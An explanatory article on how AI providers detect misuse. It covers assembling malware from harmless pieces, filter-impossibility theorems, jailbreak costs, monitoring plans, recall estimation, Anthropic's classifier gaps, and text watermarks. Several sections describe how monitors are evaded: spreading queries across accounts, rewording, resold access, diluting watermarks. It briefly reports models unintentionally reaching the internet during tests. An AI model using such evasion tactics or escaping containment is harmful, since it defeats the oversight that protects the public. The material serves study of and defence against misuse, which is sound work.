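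In October 2025, OpenAI described a real case of assembly. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests but helped with pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves. The developer probably combined them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the developer abilities unavailable from public sources. The developer used a small number of accounts and kept returning to the same code, which looked like continuing development rather than occasional testing. A provider can see that pattern only if it compares conversations.

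Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much harmful knowledge such answers give away. They compare how strongly someone believes the correct answer to a harmful question before and after using the model:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

A person whose belief rises from 10% to 90% ends up nearly certain. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the person is still very unsure. Multiplying by the final belief makes the leakage in the first case a hundred times larger than in the second.

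If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most k × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other, so the provider has to make ε very small to guarantee a low total. One defence is to withhold answers at random. Suppose the provider wants to limit the total to 1 over 100 answers, the dependence term is zero, and the most revealing answer would leak 0.2. It then has to set ε at 0.01 and can answer only 5% of the time, so honest people who ask the same questions get 5% of the benefit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with this kind of guarantee limits what honest users can learn, unless what they want to know is separate from what the harmful user wants.

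The proof assumes that the number of questions is limited and that the provider can specify the harmful questions and what its adversaries might already believe. It concerns a guarantee against leakage by filtering answers, and doesn't cover what happens if the provider links the questions to one person and closes the account. In the accompanying experiment, acceptable-looking questions drew out more harmful knowledge than a standard jailbreak. Each attempt typically took six exchanges, and a filter raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attempt. At those rates, someone who made 50 attempts would collect an average of 1.5 to 17 flags. Seventeen flags would stand out in one account's history, but one or two might not.

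### When the filter has less time than the model

Sometimes the provider's data do contain a difference between harmful and innocent use, but finding it takes more computation than the monitor can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove such a limit for filters outside the model in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem is that there can be a language model with harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model.

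The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working at once. In the proof, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The filter's developers can send the model test prompts but can't see its internals, and the filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through.

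Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result for slower filters, but in those the model cooperates with the malicious user. Another theorem covers filters on answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm of an answer is very hard to judge. A further result builds on watermarks that survive editing and covers filters that rewrite prompts.

The proof does not show that any real model has such prompts, because the researchers constructed its model to behave this way and acknowledge that it is contrived. They reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have been exploited before, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to rely on an external filter alone, but it does not show how often such filters fail in practice.

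A provider also has methods that the theorems don't cover. Probes read the model's activations, and self-assessment uses the model itself, so the filter need not be weaker than the model it guards. The provider can also check an account's payment details and history, which aren't part of the prompt. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety needs more than outside access to a model.

### Misuse that one provider can't see

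A provider cannot detect misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Neither that article nor *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so the warning doesn't establish how much of the activity a provider could have detected.

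Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and when an attempt fails, they try again in a new session. On a hosted service, each failed attempt leaves a record and may lead to a ban, but someone running a downloaded model has no account to lose.

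The victims can still detect such attacks, since the useful records are on their own networks. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that attacks at this speed and scale leave many traces for defenders to follow.

Other operators, like the dating-app company, divide their work among several AI companies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding people who used more than one model. An influence operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. Chinese-speaking users working on phishing and malware asked ChatGPT what else they could automate with DeepSeek. Four months later, OpenAI said the Chinese network that had planned the campaign against Takaichi used models on its own equipment, along with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. These are only the cases OpenAI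 caught, so they can't show what share of operators work this way.

The table of linked conversations gives an idea of how much this division weakens detection. If one company sees all 1,000 conversations, the best test catches 96% of such projects. If ten companies see 100 each, each company catches about 7%, and the chance that at least one catches a given project is about half. An honest person who used all ten would also face up to ten times the risk of a false flag.

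When access is resold or stolen, the traffic still reaches the provider, so a filter can check each request as usual. But the account no longer represents one person. A reseller may mix hundreds of customers in one account or spread one customer's requests across many accounts. If the provider closes an account, the reseller can move its customers to another, and the person responsible for the misuse may hardly notice.

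### What evasion costs

The same limits constrain people trying to evade detection, who have to resemble ordinary users while still getting useful help. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first method and to 49% with the second. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model kept roughly a seventh of its advantage over guessing with the first method and roughly half with the second.

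The loss varied so much that the researchers expect attackers to find methods that cause smaller losses. A loss that makes one model useless may also leave a much stronger model good enough for an attacker. These results therefore cover only two methods on a 2025 model, and a provider would have to repeat the measurement for each new model or method.

Finding a method also takes work. Testers sent about 53,000 queries for each serious vulnerability they found in Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, and about twice as many for each one in the exchange classifier. Jailbreaks that worked on all the test questions took an average of 27 hours to find against the older system, and the only one found against the newer system took 100 hours.

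An attacker who sent tens of thousands of queries about weapons through ordinary accounts would give the provider many chances to notice. But the attacker could do much of the practice on another model, and a method one person finds can spread to others. Expert testers working outside the paid programme also broke a later version of the system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

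### Forty chances of a flag

Long projects give a monitor many opportunities. If it has a 10% chance of flagging each harmful query, and the project takes 40 queries, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%

The calculation assumes that each query is a fresh chance. In practice, a monitor that misses one query may miss the next for the same reason, for example because it doesn't recognise the subject or because the user has found a way past it. The chance of a flag can then be far lower, even if the monitor still catches 10% of harmful queries on average:

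| How the 10% average comes about | Chance of at least one flag in 40 queries |
|---|---|
| Every query has an independent 10% chance | 98.5% |
| Half of projects have a 20% chance per query, the others none | 50% |
| The monitor flags every query in one project out of ten, and none in the others | 10% |

For a given average chance of flagging a query, any variation between projects lowers the chance of catching a project. So does repetition. If the 40 queries are reworded versions of five questions, and the monitor treats all versions of a question alike, it has only five chances and the probability falls to 41%. The projects it misses are also likely to belong to the most careful users. At a 1% chance per query, even 40 independent queries would produce a flag only a third of the time.

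A test should measure how often a monitor catches whole projects by people trying to evade it, rather than estimate this by multiplying the detection rate for single queries.

Even when a query is flagged, the flag's usefulness depends on whether the provider can link that query to the rest of the project. A ban can stop the work if all 40 queries come from one account, but if they come from 40 unconnected accounts, closing the flagged one removes only a fortieth of the work.

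### Limiting catastrophe without a robust model

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Ryan Greenblatt's post for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, turns the many-chances calculation into a plan. Greenblatt wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and doubted that developers could soon make models that always refuse harmful requests. The plan therefore relies on catching people who misuse a model before they finish.

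Greenblatt mainly considers a small group without top expertise that wants to build a biological weapon, and assumes it would need hundreds or thousands of answers to get past the practical obstacles. The provider would remove the relevant biology from its general model and offer it only through a separate, more expensive service that required identification, such as a passport. Several different monitors would check the traffic, and experts would read the most suspicious queries along with some random ones. The provider would permanently ban anyone found seeking a weapon and refer them to the FBI, and would also cut off access for anyone found attempting a jailbreak.

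No single monitor has to be very good. Suppose experts can read 0.1% of queries, the monitors have a 5% chance of flagging each harmful query for them, and building a weapon takes 100 harmful queries. The chance of catching the user in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At a million queries a day, the experts would have 1,000 to read, about as many as the 25 reviewers in the earlier example could manage.

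Greenblatt acknowledges that the plan fails if someone can consistently get past the model and all the monitors, which is the independence problem again. He hopes that varied monitors are hard to defeat together, and that users who are banned for trying can't experiment for long. To test this, the provider would ask skilled testers to try to get 50 varied weapons queries through without a very high chance of being caught.

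A large number of attempts would also be dangerous, because even with a 99.4% chance of catching each of 200 groups, about one would succeed on average. Greenblatt proposes shutting down the service or tightening its checks if more than three FBI investigations into such attempts are open at once.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the user needs hundreds of queries. If 30 answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the user 79% of the time, and if one were enough, 5%. Redwood Research's post acknowledges this possible weakness, though Greenblatt thought that so few answers probably wouldn't help much. That is less certain with today's models. A single instruction can now start an agent on a task with hundreds of steps, so the provider has many steps to check but perhaps only one decision by the user.

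Greenblatt thinks a provider can tolerate more missed misuse in cybercrime than in biology, because criminals can already hire hackers and a model mainly makes the work cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might require stopping users from making more than about 100,000 criminal queries, whereas a few hundred could be too many for a biological weapon. But bans would be less effective against cybercrime, because a provider can't easily move programming to a separate service with passport checks. The comparison with hired hackers is also weaker for an AI agent that can attack well-defended systems by itself.

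### Identity checks and shared records

An identity check makes extra accounts harder to get, which helps a provider link one person's conversations. If a person spreads 1,000 conversations evenly over 40 accounts, each account has 25, and the best test in the example catches about 1% of such accounts. If a check keeps the person to one account, the same test can use all 1,000 conversations and catches 96% of such accounts.

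Identity checks mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A passport check links every question a user asks about an illness or an employer to a legal name, and a break-in at the provider could expose both. Some people will stop asking such questions, and others will move to a service that doesn't check, which gives providers a commercial reason to be lenient. A determined group can still use a stolen document or pay someone to open an account. Greenblatt would require identification for the biology service from the start, but for a general service only if the estimated damage from crime became large enough.

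Companies can also restore links between accounts by telling each other about banned users, as OpenAI has done with Anthropic. Indicators such as email addresses can connect accounts at two providers without either revealing a conversation, but they work less well against people who use different details at each company.

Shared lists can also spread one provider's mistakes. Suppose another provider's list matches 10% of users who engage in misuse and 1 in 10,000 ordinary users. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the odds of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That is enough to justify a review, but a provider that banned every match would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. An innocent person on the list could lose access to several services at once.

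## How to estimate what goes undetected

A provider can measure a monitor's precision from its own flags. If reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and confirm misuse in 40, precision is about 8%. Recall also depends on a number that the flags don't contain:

recall = caught misuse / (caught misuse + missed misuse)

Missed conversations stay in the provider's records until it deletes them, but they aren't labeled as misuse. If the hypothetical provider's monitor misses ten harmful conversations in a day, those ten are mixed in with almost 10 million legitimate ones.

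### Why counts of bans say little

Suppose a provider correctly bans 1,000 accounts in spring and 2,000 in autumn. Misuse may have doubled, or there may have been 5,000 abusive accounts in both seasons while recall, the share of them that the provider caught, rose from 20% to 40%. The number of correct bans is the number of abusive accounts multiplied by recall, so the provider can't work out either one from the ban count alone.

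A provider can't estimate how many cases it missed from report counts alone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Hash matching, which finds only known files, produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. If all 2,018 were correct, the total number of cases of new material was about 4,000 if the classifier's recall was 50%, or about 20,000 if it was 10%.

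Published case studies are even less representative. Anthropic said the cases in its September threat report were the most notable and novel it had identified and "aren't typical misuse" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*).

### Reading a random sample

A provider can draw unflagged conversations at random and have people read them. If a share r of the unflagged conversations is misuse, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on r with 95% confidence, which is approximately

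r ≤ 3 / n

If reviewers find no misuse in 30,000 conversations, the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000. Among 10 million conversations, there could still be up to 1,000 missed cases. If the monitor caught 90, its recall could be between about 8% and 100%.

A sample of this size would take the 25 reviewers in the earlier example 30 working days. Lowering the limit from 1,000 missed cases to 10 would require reviewing 3 million conversations, which would take the same team about 12 years.

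The provider can find more misuse with the same effort by reviewing mostly conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, and reviewers read 20,000 and find two harmful ones. That suggests about ten missed cases in the group. But if they use their remaining 10,000 reviews on the other 9.9 million conversations and find nothing, those could still contain almost 3,000 cases. The monitor's worst mistakes may be among these, since a kind of misuse it can't detect will get a low score.

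Reviewers can also fail to recognise misuse when they read it. A reviewer who was given the fraudster's payroll email would probably mark it as legitimate. A random audit therefore estimates only the misuse that a careful reader can recognise from the text.

A strong language model can read a much larger sample than people can, but the misuse it misses distorts the estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge had flagged. Suppose the judge finds 60% of real misuse and all its flags are correct. The true recall of self-assessment could then be as low as 47%, if it catches none of the misuse the judge missed, or as high as 87%, if it catches all of it.

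### Planting test cases

A provider can also write harmful conversations itself, send them through the system and count the flags:

estimated recall = planted cases flagged / planted cases

The provider knows the right answer for each test case, so a few hundred cases are enough for a fairly precise estimate. Anthropic used this kind of evidence for its stricter safeguards in 2025. Its report on them listed automated evaluations and red-teaming as tests of the classifiers.

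A monitor's recall on planted cases may differ from its recall on real misuse, because the planted cases are imitations that reflect their writers' ideas of what misuse looks like. Suppose 150 of 200 planted cases are crude and 50 are subtle, and the monitor catches 98% of the crude ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Its measured recall is 83.5%. If only 30% of real misuse is crude and the monitor catches each kind at the same rate as in the test, its recall in use is about 57%. It may be lower still if real adversaries are subtle in ways the testers didn't think of.

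A provider has to run planted cases through every stage of a cascade, because a later stage can discard what an earlier one caught. In Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents its staff use, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also looked for ways round this system and found several new weaknesses.

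They also have to arrive by every route that real traffic takes. If misuse is spread evenly over the traffic,

overall recall = share of traffic the monitor checks × recall on that traffic

A blog post about the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the share of internal traffic that the company's monitors sample. In one category they sample 0.2%, so even a perfect monitor would catch only one event in 500. The post says that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in that category. Those incidents concerned the behaviour of models, not users, but a provider can estimate how much user misuse it catches in the same way, by multiplying the share of traffic sampled by the monitor's detection rate on that sample.

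### Comparing the monitor with tips

Real misuse that comes to light in some other way avoids the problem of imitation. Suppose tips from victims, banks and other companies reveal 50 abusive accounts, and the monitor had already caught 20 of them. Then

estimated recall = tipped accounts the monitor had caught / all tipped accounts = 20 / 50 = 40%

If the monitor caught 200 abusive accounts in all, the same reasoning suggests a total of 200 / 0.4 = 500. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and checking what share of a second catch is marked. With only 50 tips, the true share of abusive accounts that the monitor catches could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%.

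That range assumes that tips are no more likely to concern accounts the monitor catches than accounts it misses. But careless users are usually easier to find, both for the monitor and for the people who send tips. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive accounts, 200 careless and 800 careful, and the monitor catches half of the careless ones and none of the others. Its true recall is 10%. If 40 of 50 tips concern careless accounts, the monitor will have caught about 20 of the 50, so the estimated recall will be about 40%, four times the true figure.

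The estimate of undetected misuse can also be too high. If the monitor leads to a ban within hours, the account may never have a victim to report it, so tips will mostly concern accounts that the monitor missed. A provider should also exclude tips that resulted from its own investigations and check that the rest are correct. Many tips can't be used, because a victim may have a phishing email but no way to connect it to an account.

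### An outside count of custom GPTs

Outsiders can't sample private conversations, but they can examine what a provider displays in public. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT known as GPTs. From March to October 2024, the study's software searched the store every two weeks for the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the GPTs that came up. A language model scored these GPTs before human review.

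Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs and found that 2,051, about 1 in 370, openly broke OpenAI's rules in their names, descriptions or suggested prompts. OpenAI already used automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to find such GPTs. In September, the researchers reported the 1,804 they had found by then. Two weeks later 1,316 were gone, which suggests OpenAI agreed that most were violations. Five builders later put up new versions of GPTs that OpenAI had removed.

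The survey doesn't give the recall of OpenAI's checks, because the researchers didn't know how many GPTs the company had already rejected. The checks would have caught about 90% of the total if OpenAI had rejected 18,000, but only about 9% if it had rejected 200.

The count of 2,051 is also probably too low. It includes only GPTs that advertised a forbidden purpose, and the search favoured English. When the researchers checked web addresses instead, they found 446 GPTs linking to malicious sites, some disguised as legitimate services such as trading platforms. They also cite an earlier manual review that found eight misused GPTs among 1,000, about three times their own rate, though the two studies may have sampled or judged GPTs differently.

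### Scanning old logs again

When a provider gets a better monitor, it can run it over stored conversations and compare the results with what the old one found:

old monitor's recall ≤ its confirmed cases / (its confirmed cases + newly confirmed cases)

If the old monitor caught 90 cases and the new one finds another 60 in the same traffic, the old monitor's recall was at most 60%. It may have been much lower, since this calculation leaves out cases that both monitors missed. The provider needs the old text to run the new monitor on it, so a 30-day retention rule limits the scan to the past month.

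Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which its models had unintentionally reached the open internet, and found four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the*). An earlier review of 141,006 test runs had found three, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked whether the company could confirm that there were no others. These searches were for model behaviour, not misuse by users, but they show how a count can rise when someone searches more widely. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed similar events, as thezvi points out.

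### 133 million exchanges without biological classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a gap that no ordinary monitoring statistic would have revealed. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

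On one platform, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached reviewers. The provider's statistics for such a platform look the same as those for a platform where nobody asks anything harmful. The provider could have found the fault by planting one harmful request and checking whether it reached the review queue.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledges that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

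After discovering the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The reviewers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

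The scan is good evidence against widespread, open requests for help with a weapon. It covered all the messages, so it has no sampling error, and staff read every flagged transcript that didn't have an obvious explanation. The amount of misuse it could have missed depends on Sonnet 5's recall, R. If there were k harmful transcripts outside the two explained groups, Sonnet 5 would flag none of them with probability (1 − R)ᵏ. With 95% confidence, finding none rules out more than about four such transcripts if R is 50%, 28 if R is 10%, and 300 if R is 1%. Even these limits assume that the model misses each transcript independently, but one careful person could phrase every request in a way it didn't recognise.

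The result for the red-teaming transcripts is less certain. Finding nothing concerning in a sample of 30 is still consistent with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading the rest might not resolve the uncertainty, because red-teamers are supposed to write the same requests as a person seeking a weapon.

Anthropic is also reassured that most of the conversations were short, since it believes that serious help with a weapon takes weeks of sustained work. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages about 2,660 per person, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. Reading each suspicious contractor's conversations together would be a better check. thezvi also doubts that one conversation is harmless, because a group might be stuck on a single problem that one good answer could solve.

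The company concluded that the discovery meant an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed another problem on the same platforms. Some of the vendors' contractors had obtained an API key through a weakness in a data-collection platform and used it with models that were not part of their jobs. This access was available for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers.

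Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or customer data. The 90 minutes measure how fast the company responded. Detection took the several weeks before that, and happened because someone outside the company spoke up.

This is a single tip about misuse that monitoring had not caught. As an overlap estimate, it is consistent with any recall up to 95%, so it barely narrows down how often the company misses such cases. It does reveal a route that the company's monitoring didn't adequately cover.

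### Figures that would let outsiders judge a monitor

A provider that publishes only bans and case studies leaves outsiders unable to calculate either kind of error. A few more numbers would allow rough estimates:

| Published figure | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of traffic each monitor checks, and the length of any outage | The highest recall it could have overall |
| Flags raised, flags reviewed and cases confirmed | Precision |
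| Size of random audits, and cases found | An upper limit on missed misuse that reviewers can recognise |
| Planted cases caught, by type, and the false positive rate at the same threshold | Recall on known kinds of misuse |
| Accounts revealed by tips, and how many the monitor had already flagged | Recall on misuse that outsiders notice |
| Time from an account's first known misuse to its first flag | How much harm can happen before detection |

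A provider should report its estimates separately for each broad kind of misuse, because a monitor that catches nearly all spam and almost no weapons work could still have an excellent average. Too much detail would help people choose methods the monitor misses. A provider could avoid this by publishing results for broad categories after a delay and showing the test cases only to an auditor.

An auditor also needs access to more than the provider's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers expect different terms in future. To check recall, an auditor would have to draw the random sample,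 plant the test cases and start from a full list of the systems through which people can reach the models. Someone with only Anthropic's February report could have checked all its reasoning without learning that it omitted the contractor platforms.

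## How a watermark in generated text works

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text's choice of words. The provider creates it while the model is writing, and someone with the right key can detect it later. Because the pattern is in the text itself, it offers a starting point when a fraud victim has a phishing email but can't tell which company's model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. The provider's monitoring can't help in that case until somebody connects the email to an account.

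### A secret source of randomness

To choose each token, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. A formula called softmax turns the logits l into probabilities:

p_k = e^(l_k) / (e^(l_1) + e^(l_2) + …)

The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words and "sugary" is not, so the system uses a random number to choose between the first two.

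A watermark replaces that random number with the output of a function that takes a secret key and the last few words. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Someone with the key can take a text found anywhere, repeat the calculation at each word, and check whether the words fit the results more often than they would by chance. This check doesn't require the model or the original prompt. Some schemes also change the model's probabilities.

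### Green and red words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known scheme that changes the probabilities. For each new token, the system works as follows:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The system computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
3. The generator puts a fixed share g of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
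4. The system adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
5. It converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token.

In this basic form, anyone who knows the method can run the check. A provider can keep the check private by including a secret key in the second step.

With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the odds of each green token relative to each red one by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, that probability falls only to about 99.3%, even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark therefore affects the text mainly where several words are plausible.

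To test a text of T tokens, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, G. An unmarked text should have about gT of them, so the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

With a green share of 0.25, a 200-token text without a watermark would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If a text has 80, z is about 4.9, and the chance of a score that high in unmarked text is about 1 in 2 million. If somebody rewrites the text and 62 green tokens remain, z falls to about 2. Roughly one unmarked text in 40 would score as high, so the evidence is weak.

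The figure of 1 in 2 million relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate this far from the average. The exact calculation, treating each token as an independent draw, gives about 1 in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives than expected. Repeated phrases can cause false positives too. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an unmarked article that uses the full name 30 times gains 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each such pair only once.

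### How predictable text weakens the mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles for about 200 tokens each. With half the vocabulary green, δ = 2 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector found the mark in 98.4% of about 500 continuations. At δ = 1, it found the mark in only 76.7%. The detector wrongly flagged at most one human-written text in any run. This is consistent with the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm a rate that low.

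Most of the passages the detector missed were predictable. One, which scored −1.1, was a footballer's quotation that the model reproduced almost word for word, presumably from memory. Another was a run of ice hockey results in a fixed format. The detector missed none of the three-quarters of texts in which the model had the most choice.

The researchers also derived how many green tokens to expect:

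expected green share ≥ S × g e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1) g)

S measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different words. At the settings above, the fraction after S is 0.88. When one word is certain, S is about 0.57 and the expected green share is 50%, the same as for unmarked text. When many words are equally likely, S approaches 1 and the green share approaches 88%. The continuations had an average S of 0.807, so the formula predicted an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The actual average was 159.5.

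Length can make up for a weak mark, but only slowly, because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, texts with 40% and 30% green tokens would score as follows:

| Tokens | z if 40% are green | z if 30% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,200 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

A phishing email or a social media post often has fewer than 100 tokens. For texts this short, the provider's own logs may be better evidence than a watermark.

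### Leaving the probabilities unchanged

Adding δ makes some words more common than the model would otherwise make them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this in a lecture in November 2022. The key and the preceding words give each candidate word i a number r_i between 0 and 1. If the model gives that word a probability p_i, the system picks the word with the largest value of

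r_i^(1/p_i)

If two words are equally likely, the one with the larger number is chosen. A word with a probability of 10% has its number raised to the tenth power, so it is chosen only when that number is very close to 1. Across all possible keys, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it.

The detector recomputes r for each word in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, this averages 1 per word. In marked text, it averages 1.5 where two words were equally likely, and still 1 where only one word was possible. A marked text of 200 words, each chosen from two equally likely options, would total about 300 instead of 200, which is about 7 standard deviations more. If only 40 of the 200 words involved such a choice and the rest had no alternative, the total would be about 220, or 1.4 standard deviations more, which is too little to detect.

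*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish marked text from unmarked text, even after choosing the prompts and collecting many answers. The system first generates a passage with ordinary randomness, until the model has made enough unpredictable choices that the passage is almost certainly unique. It then combines that passage with the key to steer the text that follows. This design makes the watermark less robust, because an edit to the first passage destroys the mark on the text that depends on it.

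### SynthID-Text and its test on Gemini

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, presented in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), chooses each word through a tournament. The system draws candidate words from the model's own distribution and uses the key to assign each one a 0 or a 1. It compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. The winners go through further rounds with new values until one word remains. The detector recomputes the values for the words in a text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

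A single round shows why this can preserve the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of p. Both draws are "grey" with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p). Across all keys, "grey" wins half of those mixed pairs, so its total probability is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. The tournament still makes 1s more common. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, the probability that the winning word has a 1 is 62.5%, compared with 50% for unmarked text. According to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*, SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" mode, which strengthens the mark but slightly reduces quality.

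Google tested whether users would notice the watermark's quality-preserving mode by using it for part of Gemini's live traffic. The researchers compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked answers, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). They found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

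The live test was large enough to be good evidence that the mark does not annoy users. Ratings can miss problems, though, because most people don't rate most answers, and a user may not notice a small loss of accuracy. The test also did not measure how well the mark can be detected after people edit the text.

### What a mark costs in variety

In some schemes, the key and the preceding words fully determine each word chosen, so a user who repeats a request gets less variety. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits this loss of variety. Li Xiang, first author on its technical paper, explained the method to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, using the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance,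 and under any single key the choice remains partly random.

Entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits, can quantify the trade-off between detectability and the model's freedom to choose words. If the watermark turns a fair choice between two words into a 70–30 choice, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88. The 0.12 bits lost are also the most evidence, on average, that the detector can get from that word. Outweighing odds of a million to one takes about 20 bits of evidence, or about 170 such choices. A scheme that fully determined every such choice would need only 20, but it would leave the model no freedom. textGrain lets OpenAI limit how much entropy the watermark uses.

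OpenAI tested textGrain on Astra and found no practically meaningful loss on standard benchmarks. The company also says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but its documents give no figures for the comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

With a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to write the same thing. A 1% false positive rate is high for mass screening, since most flags would be wrong if marked text were rare.

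### Mixed and rewritten text

Suppose somebody pastes the 200-token text with 80 green tokens into a human-written document of 1,800 tokens. The combined document would have about 530 green tokens where 500 would be normal, and z would fall from 4.9 to about 1.5. A detector can avoid this dilution by testing shorter stretches separately, but because that means many more tests, each needs a stricter threshold.

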